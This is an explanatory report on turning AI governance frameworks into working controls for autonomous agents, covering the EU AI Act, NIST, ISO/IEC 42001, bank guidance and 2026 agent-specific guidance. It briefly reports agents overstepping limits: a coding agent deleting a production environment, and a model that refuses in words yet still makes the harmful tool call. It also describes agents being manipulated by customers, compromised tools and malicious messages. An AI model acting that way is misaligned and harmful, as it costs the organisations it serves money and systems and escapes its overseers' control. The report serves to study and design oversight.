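# Governing autonomous AI agents: the gap between written frameworks and working controls

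## What AI agents do, and how a written rule becomes a control

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools, with limited human involvement. Companies use agents to write and test computer code, answer customers, compare suppliers and monitor other software. Governing agents requires both written frameworks and working controls. A governance framework is a law, standard, guideline or company policy. Lawmakers and standards bodies wrote several of the best-known frameworks before agents came into wide use, including the European Union's AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a mechanism or procedure, such as a permission limit or an approval step, that puts part of a framework into practice.

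Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions. This definition is looser than the one above because it includes a system that makes a single change under close supervision, and the difference affects how to read some of the figures on agent use.

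### The loop

Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent receives a message from a buyer who wants a refund for a lamp that arrived broken. The program that runs the agent sends a language model a block of text with the shop's instructions, the buyer's message and a list of available tools. The model generates a plan, often a rough one, and then a tool call, which is a request to an outside program or service. In this case it requests the order record from the sales database.

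The model cannot reach the database itself, so the surrounding program, called the orchestrator, carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. With the price and delivery date now in the text, the model generates the next call, such as a request to the buyer for a photograph or a refund of €60. This cycle of planning, calling a tool and receiving the result repeats until the model generates a closing message or a limit on time or cost ends the work.

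Ordinary software holds a model's request before it is executed, when nothing in the outside world has changed yet. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) places most controls on a running agent at this point because the action can still be inspected.

A chatbot's output, by contrast, is text for a person. An employee who asks a chatbot whether the lamp qualifies for a refund reads the answer and then decides whether to issue the refund. That review is a safeguard, although nobody designed it as one or put it in a policy. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues of OpenAI's coding and work agent Codex, similarly distinguishes asking a chatbot questions from delegating multi-step tasks to an agent, which can inspect files, execute commands and create or change things on its own. Delegation removes the employee's review, so a company that still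 wants that safeguard has to build it.

Some agents start work without a request from a person. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, describes agents that lie dormant most of the time. A timer or a message from another program wakes the agent, which works through the loop, saves a record of what happened and goes dormant again. The shop's agent might start up at three in the morning because the courier's system has reported a lost parcel, and refund the buyer before any employee is awake.

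Checking an agent's actions one at a time can also mislead because, as Koch points out, a sequence may be unacceptable even when each action looks harmless. If the shop caps refunds at €100, four refunds of €90 to one buyer in one afternoon all pass. Testers also cannot rely on what the model writes in conversation. Koch cites experiments by Cartagena and Teixeira in which safe behaviour in text did not reliably carry over to tool calls, so a model may decline a harmful request in words and still make the call that fulfils it.

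### How widely organisations use agents, and how long agents run

Large companies account for most of the recent growth in the use of agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling up agents, against 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as "scaling", so the trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves. In OpenAI's usage records, Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that each week more than a tenth of users manage three or more agents at once.

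Measured by time, most stretches of unattended work by AI agents are short. Anthropic found that in the winter of 2025–26, the median stretch in Claude Code, its programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds before the agent stopped or the user interrupted it. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes in early January, nearly double the figure three months earlier. These figures predate 14 August 2026, when, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check replaced user approval of each action as the default for new sessions on its main plans for individuals and teams.

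The other yardstick is the size of the task, measured in the hours a person would need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates a 46% success rate in October 2026 for the company's own agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam applies an 80% success threshold to OpenAI's data and a similar release from Google. At that threshold, the task length falls to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. The two sets of figures are compatible, because an agent that often finishes long tasks can still fail far too often to be left unsupervised with a payment system.

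Most of what agents do is mundane. Anthropic sampled about a million tool calls made through its public API and found that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or roughly 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model classified the calls, and its labels don't account for any review that took place outside the text it was given. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, where developers routinely keep old versions of their work, so the irreversible share could well rise as agents move into finance and customer service.

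### One rule, from sentence to evidence

People use "governance" for at least four different things, and much confusion comes from treating one as proof of another. Koch distinguishes the governance objective, the technical control, the runtime guardrail and the assurance evidence. The rule in the shop's staff handbook that only authorised staff may issue refunds shows how these differ.

That sentence is a governance objective: it states what should hold. Its purpose is to ensure that money leaves the company only when someone with the authority to decide, and who will answer for the decision, has agreed. But the manager who wrote it was thinking of people, so it is unclear whether the agent counts as "staff". If the agent works through an authorised employee's login, every refund it issues complies with the wording, even though no authorised person has agreed to it. Somebody at the shop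 has to settle this question before an engineer can build a control. Suppose the shop decides that the agent may prepare a refund, but only an employee on the finance department's list may release it.

The controls are the measures that enforce that decision. The shop gives the agent its own account in the payment system, one that cannot release money, and builds a screen where listed employees review each prepared refund and approve or reject it. The account limit applies least privilege, the principle that an agent should have only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The shop can put much of this in place before the agent handles its first complaint.

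A runtime control, which Koch calls a "runtime guardrail", allows, blocks, delays or escalates an agent's actions while the agent is working. At the shop, it is a small program between the agent and the payment service. When a refund call arrives, the program checks that there is an approval, that the approver is on the current list, and that the amount matches the one the approver saw. If any check fails, the program blocks the refund and sends the case to an employee. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "do not issue refunds without authorisation", is much weaker. It makes the forbidden call less likely, but it can't stop the payment if the model generates the call anyway.

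Assurance evidence is material an outsider could later use to establish that the control existed, ran and had an effect. For each refund, the shop would keep the agent's account name, the approver's name, the version of the list in force and the payment reference. It would also keep the refused calls and the results of tests in which someone tried to get a refund without approval, because a log of successful refunds alone would look the same whether the check worked or had been switched off.

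Not every written rule can become an automatic check. "Refund decisions should be fair" is a good objective, but no program can determine fairness from the contents of one tool call. Deciding which rules suit automatic checks is a skill in itself.

### Three gaps

The chain from sentence to evidence can break in different places, and the repair depends on the place.

A coverage gap exists when the framework lacks a requirement needed to govern an agent, and closing it means changing the document. The handbook restricts which employees may issue refunds but does not cover software, so the agent can issue them without breaking any rule.

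An implementation gap exists when a framework requires something that no control enforces. The shop's handbook requires an employee to approve every refund an agent prepares, but the agent's account can release money directly and no program checks for the approval. The shop needs engineering time and a named person responsible for getting the check built, because redrafting the handbook would not stop the agent from releasing money without approval.

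In an effectiveness gap, a control exists and runs but does not achieve its purpose. The approval screen works as designed, but a tired employee approves 300 refunds a day without reading them. The shop has to test the control, find out why it fails, and redesign or replace it.

Real failures can fall into more than one of these categories. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes three ways a purchasing agent could go wrong when it may order only from approved suppliers. In the first, the agent retrieves an outdated supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to an unapproved firm, because sending the order did not depend on passing a check against the approved list. In the second, the agent waits for approval as it should, but the record does not show who gave it, so the purchase may be fine but nobody can demonstrate that. In the third, a crude rule blocks every supplier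 outside the catalogue, including one that the company needs in an emergency and that its policy allows as an exception. These cases are hypothetical, but they show that a control can fail by stopping too much, and that missing evidence leaves an organisation unable to tell which gap it has.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that an automated monitor checked every action before it was executed. The monitor examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or upwards of 21,000 actions. On these figures there is no implementation gap, because the control exists and runs on every action. But the block rate doesn't show whether the control is effective, since it doesn't measure how many harmful actions got through or how many of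 the blocked ones were harmless. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place outside evaluators within the company to verify its safety practices and monitor such figures. Those evaluators would need to look at both of the missing numbers.

### Do agents need new frameworks?

Some argue that agents need their own frameworks, and others that the existing ones would be enough if organisations implemented them. Koch is close to the second view. Existing standards already contain the right objectives, such as accountability, risk assessment and continual monitoring, and their drafters deliberately left out technical detail. The organisations that use the standards still have to translate these objectives into controls. There are also practical reasons to keep the existing frameworks. A company that has not implemented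 its current framework is unlikely to do better with a second one, and a standard that specified how to handle tool calls might be out of date within a couple of years.

The case for new frameworks can start from Koch's concession, in the same paper, that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent has no meaningful runtime controls. Koch sees this as a difference of category, since nobody should expect a management standard to double as a software specification. But if an organisation can comply fully without the controls that matter most for agents, the framework does not require those controls, which is by definition a coverage gap. Agents also raise questions that people writing a framework for chatbots or prediction software had little reason to address, such as whose authority an agent carries when it acts for one person inside another company's systems. NIST,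 which publishes one of the main existing frameworks, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that covers agents' identity and authorisation. It would have had little reason to do so if it thought its earlier framework was sufficient, though it is adding to that framework and has not replaced it.

Neither side has much data. Koch worked from public descriptions of the international standards, not their full clauses, so any claim about what they leave out is provisional. Koch and Wellbrock synthesize other people's work and report no new measurements. The answer probably differs from rule to rule. For refunds, adding one sentence to the handbook closes the coverage gap, and the remaining work is engineering. When an agent passes its task to agents run by other firms, it is much less clear that any existing document assigns responsibility, and finding out means reading what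 the documents require.

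## What frameworks written before agents assume, and what they miss

The best-known AI governance frameworks differ in who must follow them and what they cover. The European Union's AI Act is a binding law about AI products. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary and cover how an organisation manages its AI. The US bank regulators' guidance on model risk, known as SR 26-2, covers the quantitative models that banks use in decisions such as lending. It is the only one of the four written after agents became common, and it deliberately excludes them.

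### What the four documents require

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. The Act applies to companies anywhere that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output that people use there. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, trace its design to EU product safety law. The Act bans a few practices and requires makers of "high-risk" systems to check them against a list of requirements before selling them. In most cases no outside inspector takes part, though authorities can later order a recall or impose fines. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products.

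NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as reliability and security, and four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Roughly, an organisation decides who is responsible for AI risk, works out where a system will operate and what could go wrong, measures those risks and acts on the results. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) points out that these functions describe what an organisation does rather than how its systems behave. An online shop could work through all four for its refund agent and still wrongly conclude that the agent needs no spending limit.

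ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, requires an organisation to run a management system for AI, with policies, assigned roles, resources, impact assessments, rules for data, and information for outsiders with an interest in the system. The organisation must review all of these in a repeating cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. An outside auditor can certify that it meets the standard. But as Galdon Clavell and colleagues note, the standard governs whether a company has a procedure for assessing impacts, not what its model does under test.

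A company also cannot use ISO/IEC 42001 as a substitute for the AI Act's own quality management requirements. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the ISO standard manages risk to the organisation, whereas the draft European standard for the Act concerns risk to people outside it. For example, an agent that wrongly rejects job applicants may seriously harm them with almost no effect on the employer. The paper slightly overstates the difference, because the ISO standard also requires impact assessments. But the European standards bodies reached the same conclusion in December 2025, announcing that ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements.

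The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve letter SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes sound practice as keeping an inventory of models, normally testing each one before first use, comparing its output with what later happened, and having independent experts challenge it. None of this is enforceable, and the regulators state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

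Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to work out suitable controls through its own risk management. A bank that applied the 2011 guidance to agents by analogy may continue to do so, but can no longer cite the regulators' text as the reason.

### Which agents count as high-risk

The AI Act has no legal category for agents, but its definition of an AI system easily fits them. An AI system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". A refund agent does all of this. The European Commission takes the same view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of answers for companies, and adds that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model.

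Most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. Or its provider may intend it for use in one of the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, access to credit, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

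Which rules apply therefore depends on what the agent is for, and hardly at all on how it works. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine common kinds and match each to the relevant laws. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk and must meet the full set of requirements. A customer-service agent that issues refunds must tell customers they are dealing with AI, and the company running it must follow data protection law. The high-risk rules don't apply to this agent unless it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance. Both agents may run on the same model with the same software around it.

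This way of sorting can miss agents that do a lot of damage. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a production environment and set off a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. Coding agents are normally not on the high-risk list, but agents that manage critical infrastructure can be, and lawyers could argue over which description fits a coding agent with access to a cloud provider's live systems.

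General-purpose agents are harder to classify, since their makers sell them for almost anything. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, a general-purpose system would be high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A statement that an office agent is not for hiring or credit would not be enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The guidelines were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

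Even with good guidelines, some cases will stay unclear. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that trains employees on the job, which may or may not count as vocational training under Annex III. They also cite a March 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Lawmakers had not yet settled the Act's final text at that point, so the share may be lower now.

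### Fixed bounds and stable risks

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three unstated assumptions: a system's bounds are fixed when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and lawmakers can divide responsibility among parties with clear roles. They accept that these assumptions may work for many conventional AI systems but find them brittle for agents.

What an agent can do depends on the tools and permissions somebody gives it, often long after the model's release, so the bounds of the system can change. If a shop's customer service agent can only answer questions, and an employee then connects it to the payment service, the system can now lose the shop money, even though its model and official purpose haven't changed.

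Gardhouse and colleagues challenge the assumption that risks are stable by pointing to Anthropic's experiments with an agent that ran a small office vending machine. In the first trial, the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who pressed for them. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then went to the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The earlier results did not predict these losses because the new customers tried new tricks.

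This matters for Article 15 of the Act, which requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and providers to declare how they measured it. That works for image recognition, where testers can compare a program's answers with correct labels. It works much less well for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, because speed, fairness and local priorities conflict and no single allocation is correct. Article 15 also requires robustness, meaning resilience to errors and to interaction with people and other systems. Gardhouse and colleagues think this requirement is more useful, but the Act's examples are backup systems and fail-safe plans, which would have helped little in the vending machine case.

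The difference from older software is one of degree. A credit model that works in one country can fail in another. The Act accounts for changing risks in Article 9, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk continuously throughout the system's life. But the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A provider can't design out the risks of everything a customer might later connect to its agent, so the assumption about bounds limits even the article that deals best with changing risks.

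The rules for general-purpose models come closest to addressing agents directly. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which 24 companies had signed by mid-2026, providers of the most capable models evaluate them in realistic conditions, including with tools attached, and assess the risk of losing control of them. But Gardhouse and colleagues find little in the code about how to control an agent once it is running. For example, it contains no specific provisions on emergency stops or oversight procedures. A model provider's tests also cannot show how a particular shop has connected its agent.

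### Who is responsible for what

The Act divides responsibility among three roles. Suppose the shop buys its agent from a software firm, which built it on a large AI company's model. The AI company is the model provider, the software firm is the system provider, and the shop is the deployer. A shop that builds its own agent on the same model is both system provider and deployer.

Model providers must document their models and explain to the firms that build on them what the models can and cannot do. Providers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. If the agent is high-risk, the system provider has most of the remaining duties, including managing risk, ensuring accuracy and designing the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge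 of oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs and suspend it if serious risks appear.

This division gives the lightest duties to the deployer, which perhaps has the most control because it chooses the agent's tools, permissions and surroundings. The software firm has to manage risks without knowing those choices in advance and without full insight into the model. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the makers of the tools an agent uses, such as a payment service or a database, are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. Their part in managing risk depends mainly on contracts. After an accident, investigators may need records from all of these companies to establish which component failed.

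Roles can also change. If the shop starts using its customer-service agent to rank job applicants, the system becomes high-risk and Article 25 makes the shop its provider, with all of a provider's duties. A 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help by handing over technical documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers should not adapt its system for high-risk use. A cautious vendor therefore has a reason to write that exclusion into every contract, which would leave the shop with a provider's duties and little of the information it needs to carry them out.

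Article 14, on human oversight, has the same problem. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

Gardhouse and colleagues object that an agent may act too fast for anyone to follow, and that stopping it doesn't undo an email already sent or a payment already made. They also argue that the provider must design and describe oversight measures, but that the deployer has no clear obligation to implement them. This second objection depends on how one reads the deployer's duty to follow the provider's instructions. A regulator could well decide that an approval step in those instructions is as binding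 as the rest.

The objection about speed is stronger, but Nannini and colleagues stress that Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a person doesn't have to approve every action. The provider's risk assessment determines which actions need a check in advance. If an agent can take an irreversible action that would leave an unacceptable risk to people's health, safety or rights, someone must be able to intervene before it happens, not just review a log afterwards. Whether people use such powers well is a separate question, which depends on evidence about human approval. Article 14 requires nothing for the shop's refund agent, because the agent is not high-risk.

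### When an agent changes after its assessment

Product safety law needs a way to decide when a changed product is a new one. The AI Act's test is whether the system has undergone a "substantial modification" after going on sale or into use. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, and a customer who makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

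The idea works well for a washing machine's software update, which has a date, a version number and an author. But agents can change without an update. A hiring agent can illustrate the three cases that Nannini and colleagues distinguish.

If the agent chooses among ten search tools that its provider documented and tested, its behaviour varies from day to day, but there is no substantial modification because the provider anticipated and assessed that variation. If the agent retrains itself on recruiters' decisions, the model changes, and that may well be a substantial modification unless the provider planned and tested for it. The hardest case is an agent that keeps notes between sessions and slowly begins to favour applicants who resemble earlier hires, because nobody installed an update and nobody can tell when it became a different system.

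Nannini and colleagues call this last case behavioural drift. Their main conclusion is that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the Act if the provider cannot trace this drift. If a provider cannot tell ordinary variation from a real shift, it cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed, or that it meets the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging.

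The conclusion applies only to agents that are both high-risk and impossible to trace. Nannini and colleagues describe how a provider could address the tracing problem by saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, setting thresholds that trigger a review, and recording how it decides whether a change is substantial. An agent with a fixed list of tools and no memory between sessions should be much easier to defend.

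How well those measures would work is uncertain. Nannini and colleagues report that developers lack validated methods for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems. But they also cite research by Rath that measures such drift, which suggests that the task is possible but the methods are immature.

Part of their analysis is out of date. In April 2026, they expected enforcement of the high-risk rules to begin that August and described the requirements as already binding, but lawmakers later moved the date.

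### The delay to the high-risk rules

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, they begin on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues.

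In December 2026, a company in the EU that uses an agent to screen CVs therefore has another year before the Act's high-risk requirements apply. Until then, no regulator can enforce those requirements, and the finding about untraceable drift is a prediction of which agents would fail them. Other duties already apply, including those on providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. These standards turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into procedures a company can follow, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the drafters to settle how human oversight should work for autonomous agents, how to manage data that an agent collects continuously, and how to judge performance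 on open-ended tasks. The drafters now have a chance to do this, but in the meantime companies will deploy many more agents, and some will build their processes around systems that were never designed to meet the standards.

### The case for leaving agents undefined

Defenders of the existing rules have a good argument for leaving agents undefined. Nannini and colleagues, despite their worries about drift, describe the omission as deliberate. Lawmakers chose to regulate AI systems by what they do and where people use them, so that the law would not need rewriting whenever engineers changed their designs. The law firm Steptoe similarly describes agents as subject to overlapping existing laws, with no separate legal regime.

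A definition of "AI agent" would have caused problems too. The Commission notes that people use the term inconsistently and that the boundary between agents and other AI is still changing. A definition from 2021 would probably describe the wrong systems today. Companies could also design products to fall outside it. If the law defined an agent as software that acts without human confirmation, a vendor could add a confirmation button that everybody clicks without reading and claim its product was no longer an agent.

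General wording can also produce specific demands. The Act does not mention agents, but Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to misuse them. Nannini and colleagues derive least privilege for agents from this requirement. An agent that summarises email, for example, should be able to read the mailbox but not to send or delete anything, even if a malicious message contains instructions to do so.

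Other laws apply whatever the AI Act's timetable. Almost every agent handles personal data and so falls under the EU's data protection law. In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned that organisations remain fully accountable for the highly autonomous agents they use. A revised EU directive on product liability, due to take effect in late 2026, makes producers liable for damage from defective software without proof of fault. European banks have had to follow binding rules on the resilience of their technology since January 2025. An American bank whose agent misdirects payments can't use footnote 3 of SR 26-2 as a defence, because its duty to operate lawfully and safely comes from banking law rather than from the guidance.

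Existing law therefore already applies to agents, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to decide what to build. A bank with a duty to operate safely will be in trouble if its agent loses customers' money, but the duty doesn't specify whether the agent needs an approval step or who should be able to stop it. Liability law works mostly after the damage is done, although the prospect of paying compensation may encourage care beforehand.

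Nannini and colleagues also find that general duties leave a gap for agents that are neither high-risk nor part of a physical product. The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to these agents. The EU's general product safety rules probably don't cover stand-alone software, and its Cyber Resilience Act covers security against attack, not harm from normal operation. No EU regime therefore requires anyone to check, before such an agent goes into use, that it will not harm people when it works as designed. The shop's refund agent and most office assistants fall into this gap.

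### Testing a framework by the word "agent"

Galdon Clavell and colleagues compare the publication dates of 18 frameworks with the rise of agents, which they say began in late 2024. They find that every framework with binding obligations was complete before agents emerged or as they did. The frameworks that cover agents directly, they write, all date from 2025 or later. Their argument is more careful than the popular one that a framework fails because it doesn't contain the word "agent".

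The timeline is good evidence that the drafters of the older frameworks did not have today's agents in mind, but weaker evidence about what those frameworks require. The accompanying table of coverage lists ISO/IEC 42001 as a close match for bias, partly because it requires an impact assessment, but as no match for agents. Yet as Galdon Clavell and colleagues explain, that requirement names no categories of risk, so it applies to an agent as much as to a biased scoring model. The table also lists AIR 2024, a 2024 catalogue of risks, as a close match for agents, which conflicts with the statement that all direct coverage is more recent. Staff at Eticas judged the matches and call them tentative. Eticas sells AI audits, an interest that the paper discloses.

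Searching a framework for the word "agent" is a poor way to tell whether it covers agents, and the AI Act and SR 26-2 are the clearest examples. The Act has no category for agents but covers nearly all of them as AI systems, while SR 26-2 mentions agentic AI in order to exclude it.

A better test takes something that governing an agent requires and checks whether a sentence in the framework demands it and whether someone has to comply. For example, a person must be able to stop a hiring agent. Article 14 of the AI Act requires this of the provider from December 2027, so there is no coverage gap, although the requirement may prove hard to meet. Someone must also notice when the agent has gradually become a different system. The Act's drafters wrote its rule on changed systems for distinct changes, and it fits gradual ones badly. This is at least a partial coverage gap, which the coming standards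 could narrow.

The shop's refund agent needs a basic rule that only an authorised person can release money, and none of the four documents contains one. Under NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the shop would assess the risk, and a competent assessment should lead to the rule, but the shop still decides whether to adopt it. Somebody also has to be responsible if an agent relies on another company's tool and the tool fails, and the AI Act leaves this largely to contracts. Adding the word "agent" to any of these documents would neither supply the refund rule nor establish who is responsible for a failed tool.

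## What guidance written for agents adds

In 2026, governments published guidance written specifically for AI agents. The five most important documents are a framework from Singapore, security advice from six cyber agencies in five countries, a Chinese policy on "intelligent agents", NIST design principles for agу identity, and a US guide to handling incidents in which an agent breaks its limits. None is legally binding, but they contain much of what the older frameworks lack, including limits on what an agent can access and approval for actions that are hard to undo.

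### Sorting agents by what they can do

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented. The framework covers limiting risk before deployment, making people accountable, adding technical controls and preparing the people who use agents.

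Much of that would suit any AI system, but the risk assessment is more specific to agents. It separates an agent's "action-space", meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how freely it chooses its next step. An agent that follows a fixed script can still be dangerous if the script ends in a bank transfer. IMDA also considers factors such as whether the agent can change data or only read it, whether its actions are reversible, and whether it reads material from outsiders who may be trying to manipulate it.

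The online shop's refund agent falls outside the EU's high-risk rules, but it deserves serious attention under IMDA's factors because it moves money and reads messages from strangers. A coding agent with access to live systems also deserves serious attention under those factors.

In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a company that sells automation software, applied such factors to its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

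Those tiers are easy to test by submitting a request for a security change and checking whether the agent can act on it. But while the case study reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year on licences, it doesn't report an error rate. Dayos also counts access requests as fully reversible, which seems too generous, because someone given access by mistake may have already read files by the time the company withdraws it.

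IMDA gives more direct advice on testing in a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that came with few security controls. IMDA advises organisations to attempt forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions hold. Where possible, they should also enforce human approval through the surrounding system instead of relying on the prompt.

### Advice from the cyber agencies

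The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It is for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, with separate advice for developers, vendors and operators of agents.

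The agencies' bluntest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a simpler solution would do, or whether the task needs doing at all. Yet they observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and much of their advice concerns high-risk actions. This fits awkwardly with the first recommendation, which they presumably expect many organisations to ignore.

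In one scenario from the guidance, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program with extensive rights that someone with fewer rights manipulates into acting for them.

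Several of the recommended defences are specific enough to test. The organisation should keep a register of its agents and deny access to any agent that isn't on it. It should check authorisation at every request instead of once at start-up, and issue temporary credentials for high-impact actions. Agents should have no write access to logs and no ability to change their own privileges. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. At the shop, a tester could start an unregistered agent and see whether the payment service denies it access.

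Other recommendations, such as building "AI literacy" across the organisation, are too loose for that. The agencies also concede that current evaluation methods can miss critical problems, which makes it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. A tester can therefore show that a particular restriction worked at the time of the test, which is useful but does not show that the agent is secure.

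The agencies mostly side with those who think agents don't need frameworks of their own. They want organisations to manage agents within established cyber security frameworks, because agents are still software on ordinary computers and networks. But they also warn that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and that the relevant standards are immature.

### China's policy on intelligent agents

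Three Chinese government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued their Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents on 8 May 2026. The Opinions lack the force of law, as Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) explains, though people often call them rules. They mainly set out a programme for regulators, standards bodies and industry, and they devote at least as much text to promoting agents as to restraining them. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) counts 19 recommended areas of use. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official links the policy to a national target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. The official also gives privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and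 loss of control as the reasons for caution.

As translated in Coinlive's *China's first agent policy is introduced*, the policy's most distinctive provision distinguishes decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. Even for the last kind, users keep the right to know and the final say, and the agent may not go beyond what the user authorised.

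That limit is testable once someone has written down what the user authorised, but it works better for a personal assistant than for a company's agent. When the shop's agent handles a refund, the "user" could be the buyer typing to it or the shop whose money it spends, and they want different things. The provision doesn't specify which of them has the final say.

The policy also sets out stricter rules for sensitive sectors. Regulators would decide which uses to permit and could require registration, testing and the recall of faulty products. Low-risk uses, such as routine office work, would rely largely on companies' own testing. The other four documents leave enforcement to the organisations that read them, so this policy offers the clearest way to make guidance binding, though regulators still have to specify the uses. According to Sinocism's translation, the policy also supports mandatory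 standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026) records that the committee issued more detailed guidelines on 1 July for organisations that deploy or use agents. Legislation may follow. The State Council's 2026 plan called for faster progress on AI law, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

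### NIST's project on agent identity

If the shop's agent works through an employee's login, the payment records show that the employee issued every refund. NIST's project on this problem began with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October NIST published ten principles based on those responses in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three co-authors, 2026). The post is for organisations that deploy agents and for technical standards bodies, and it creates no obligations.

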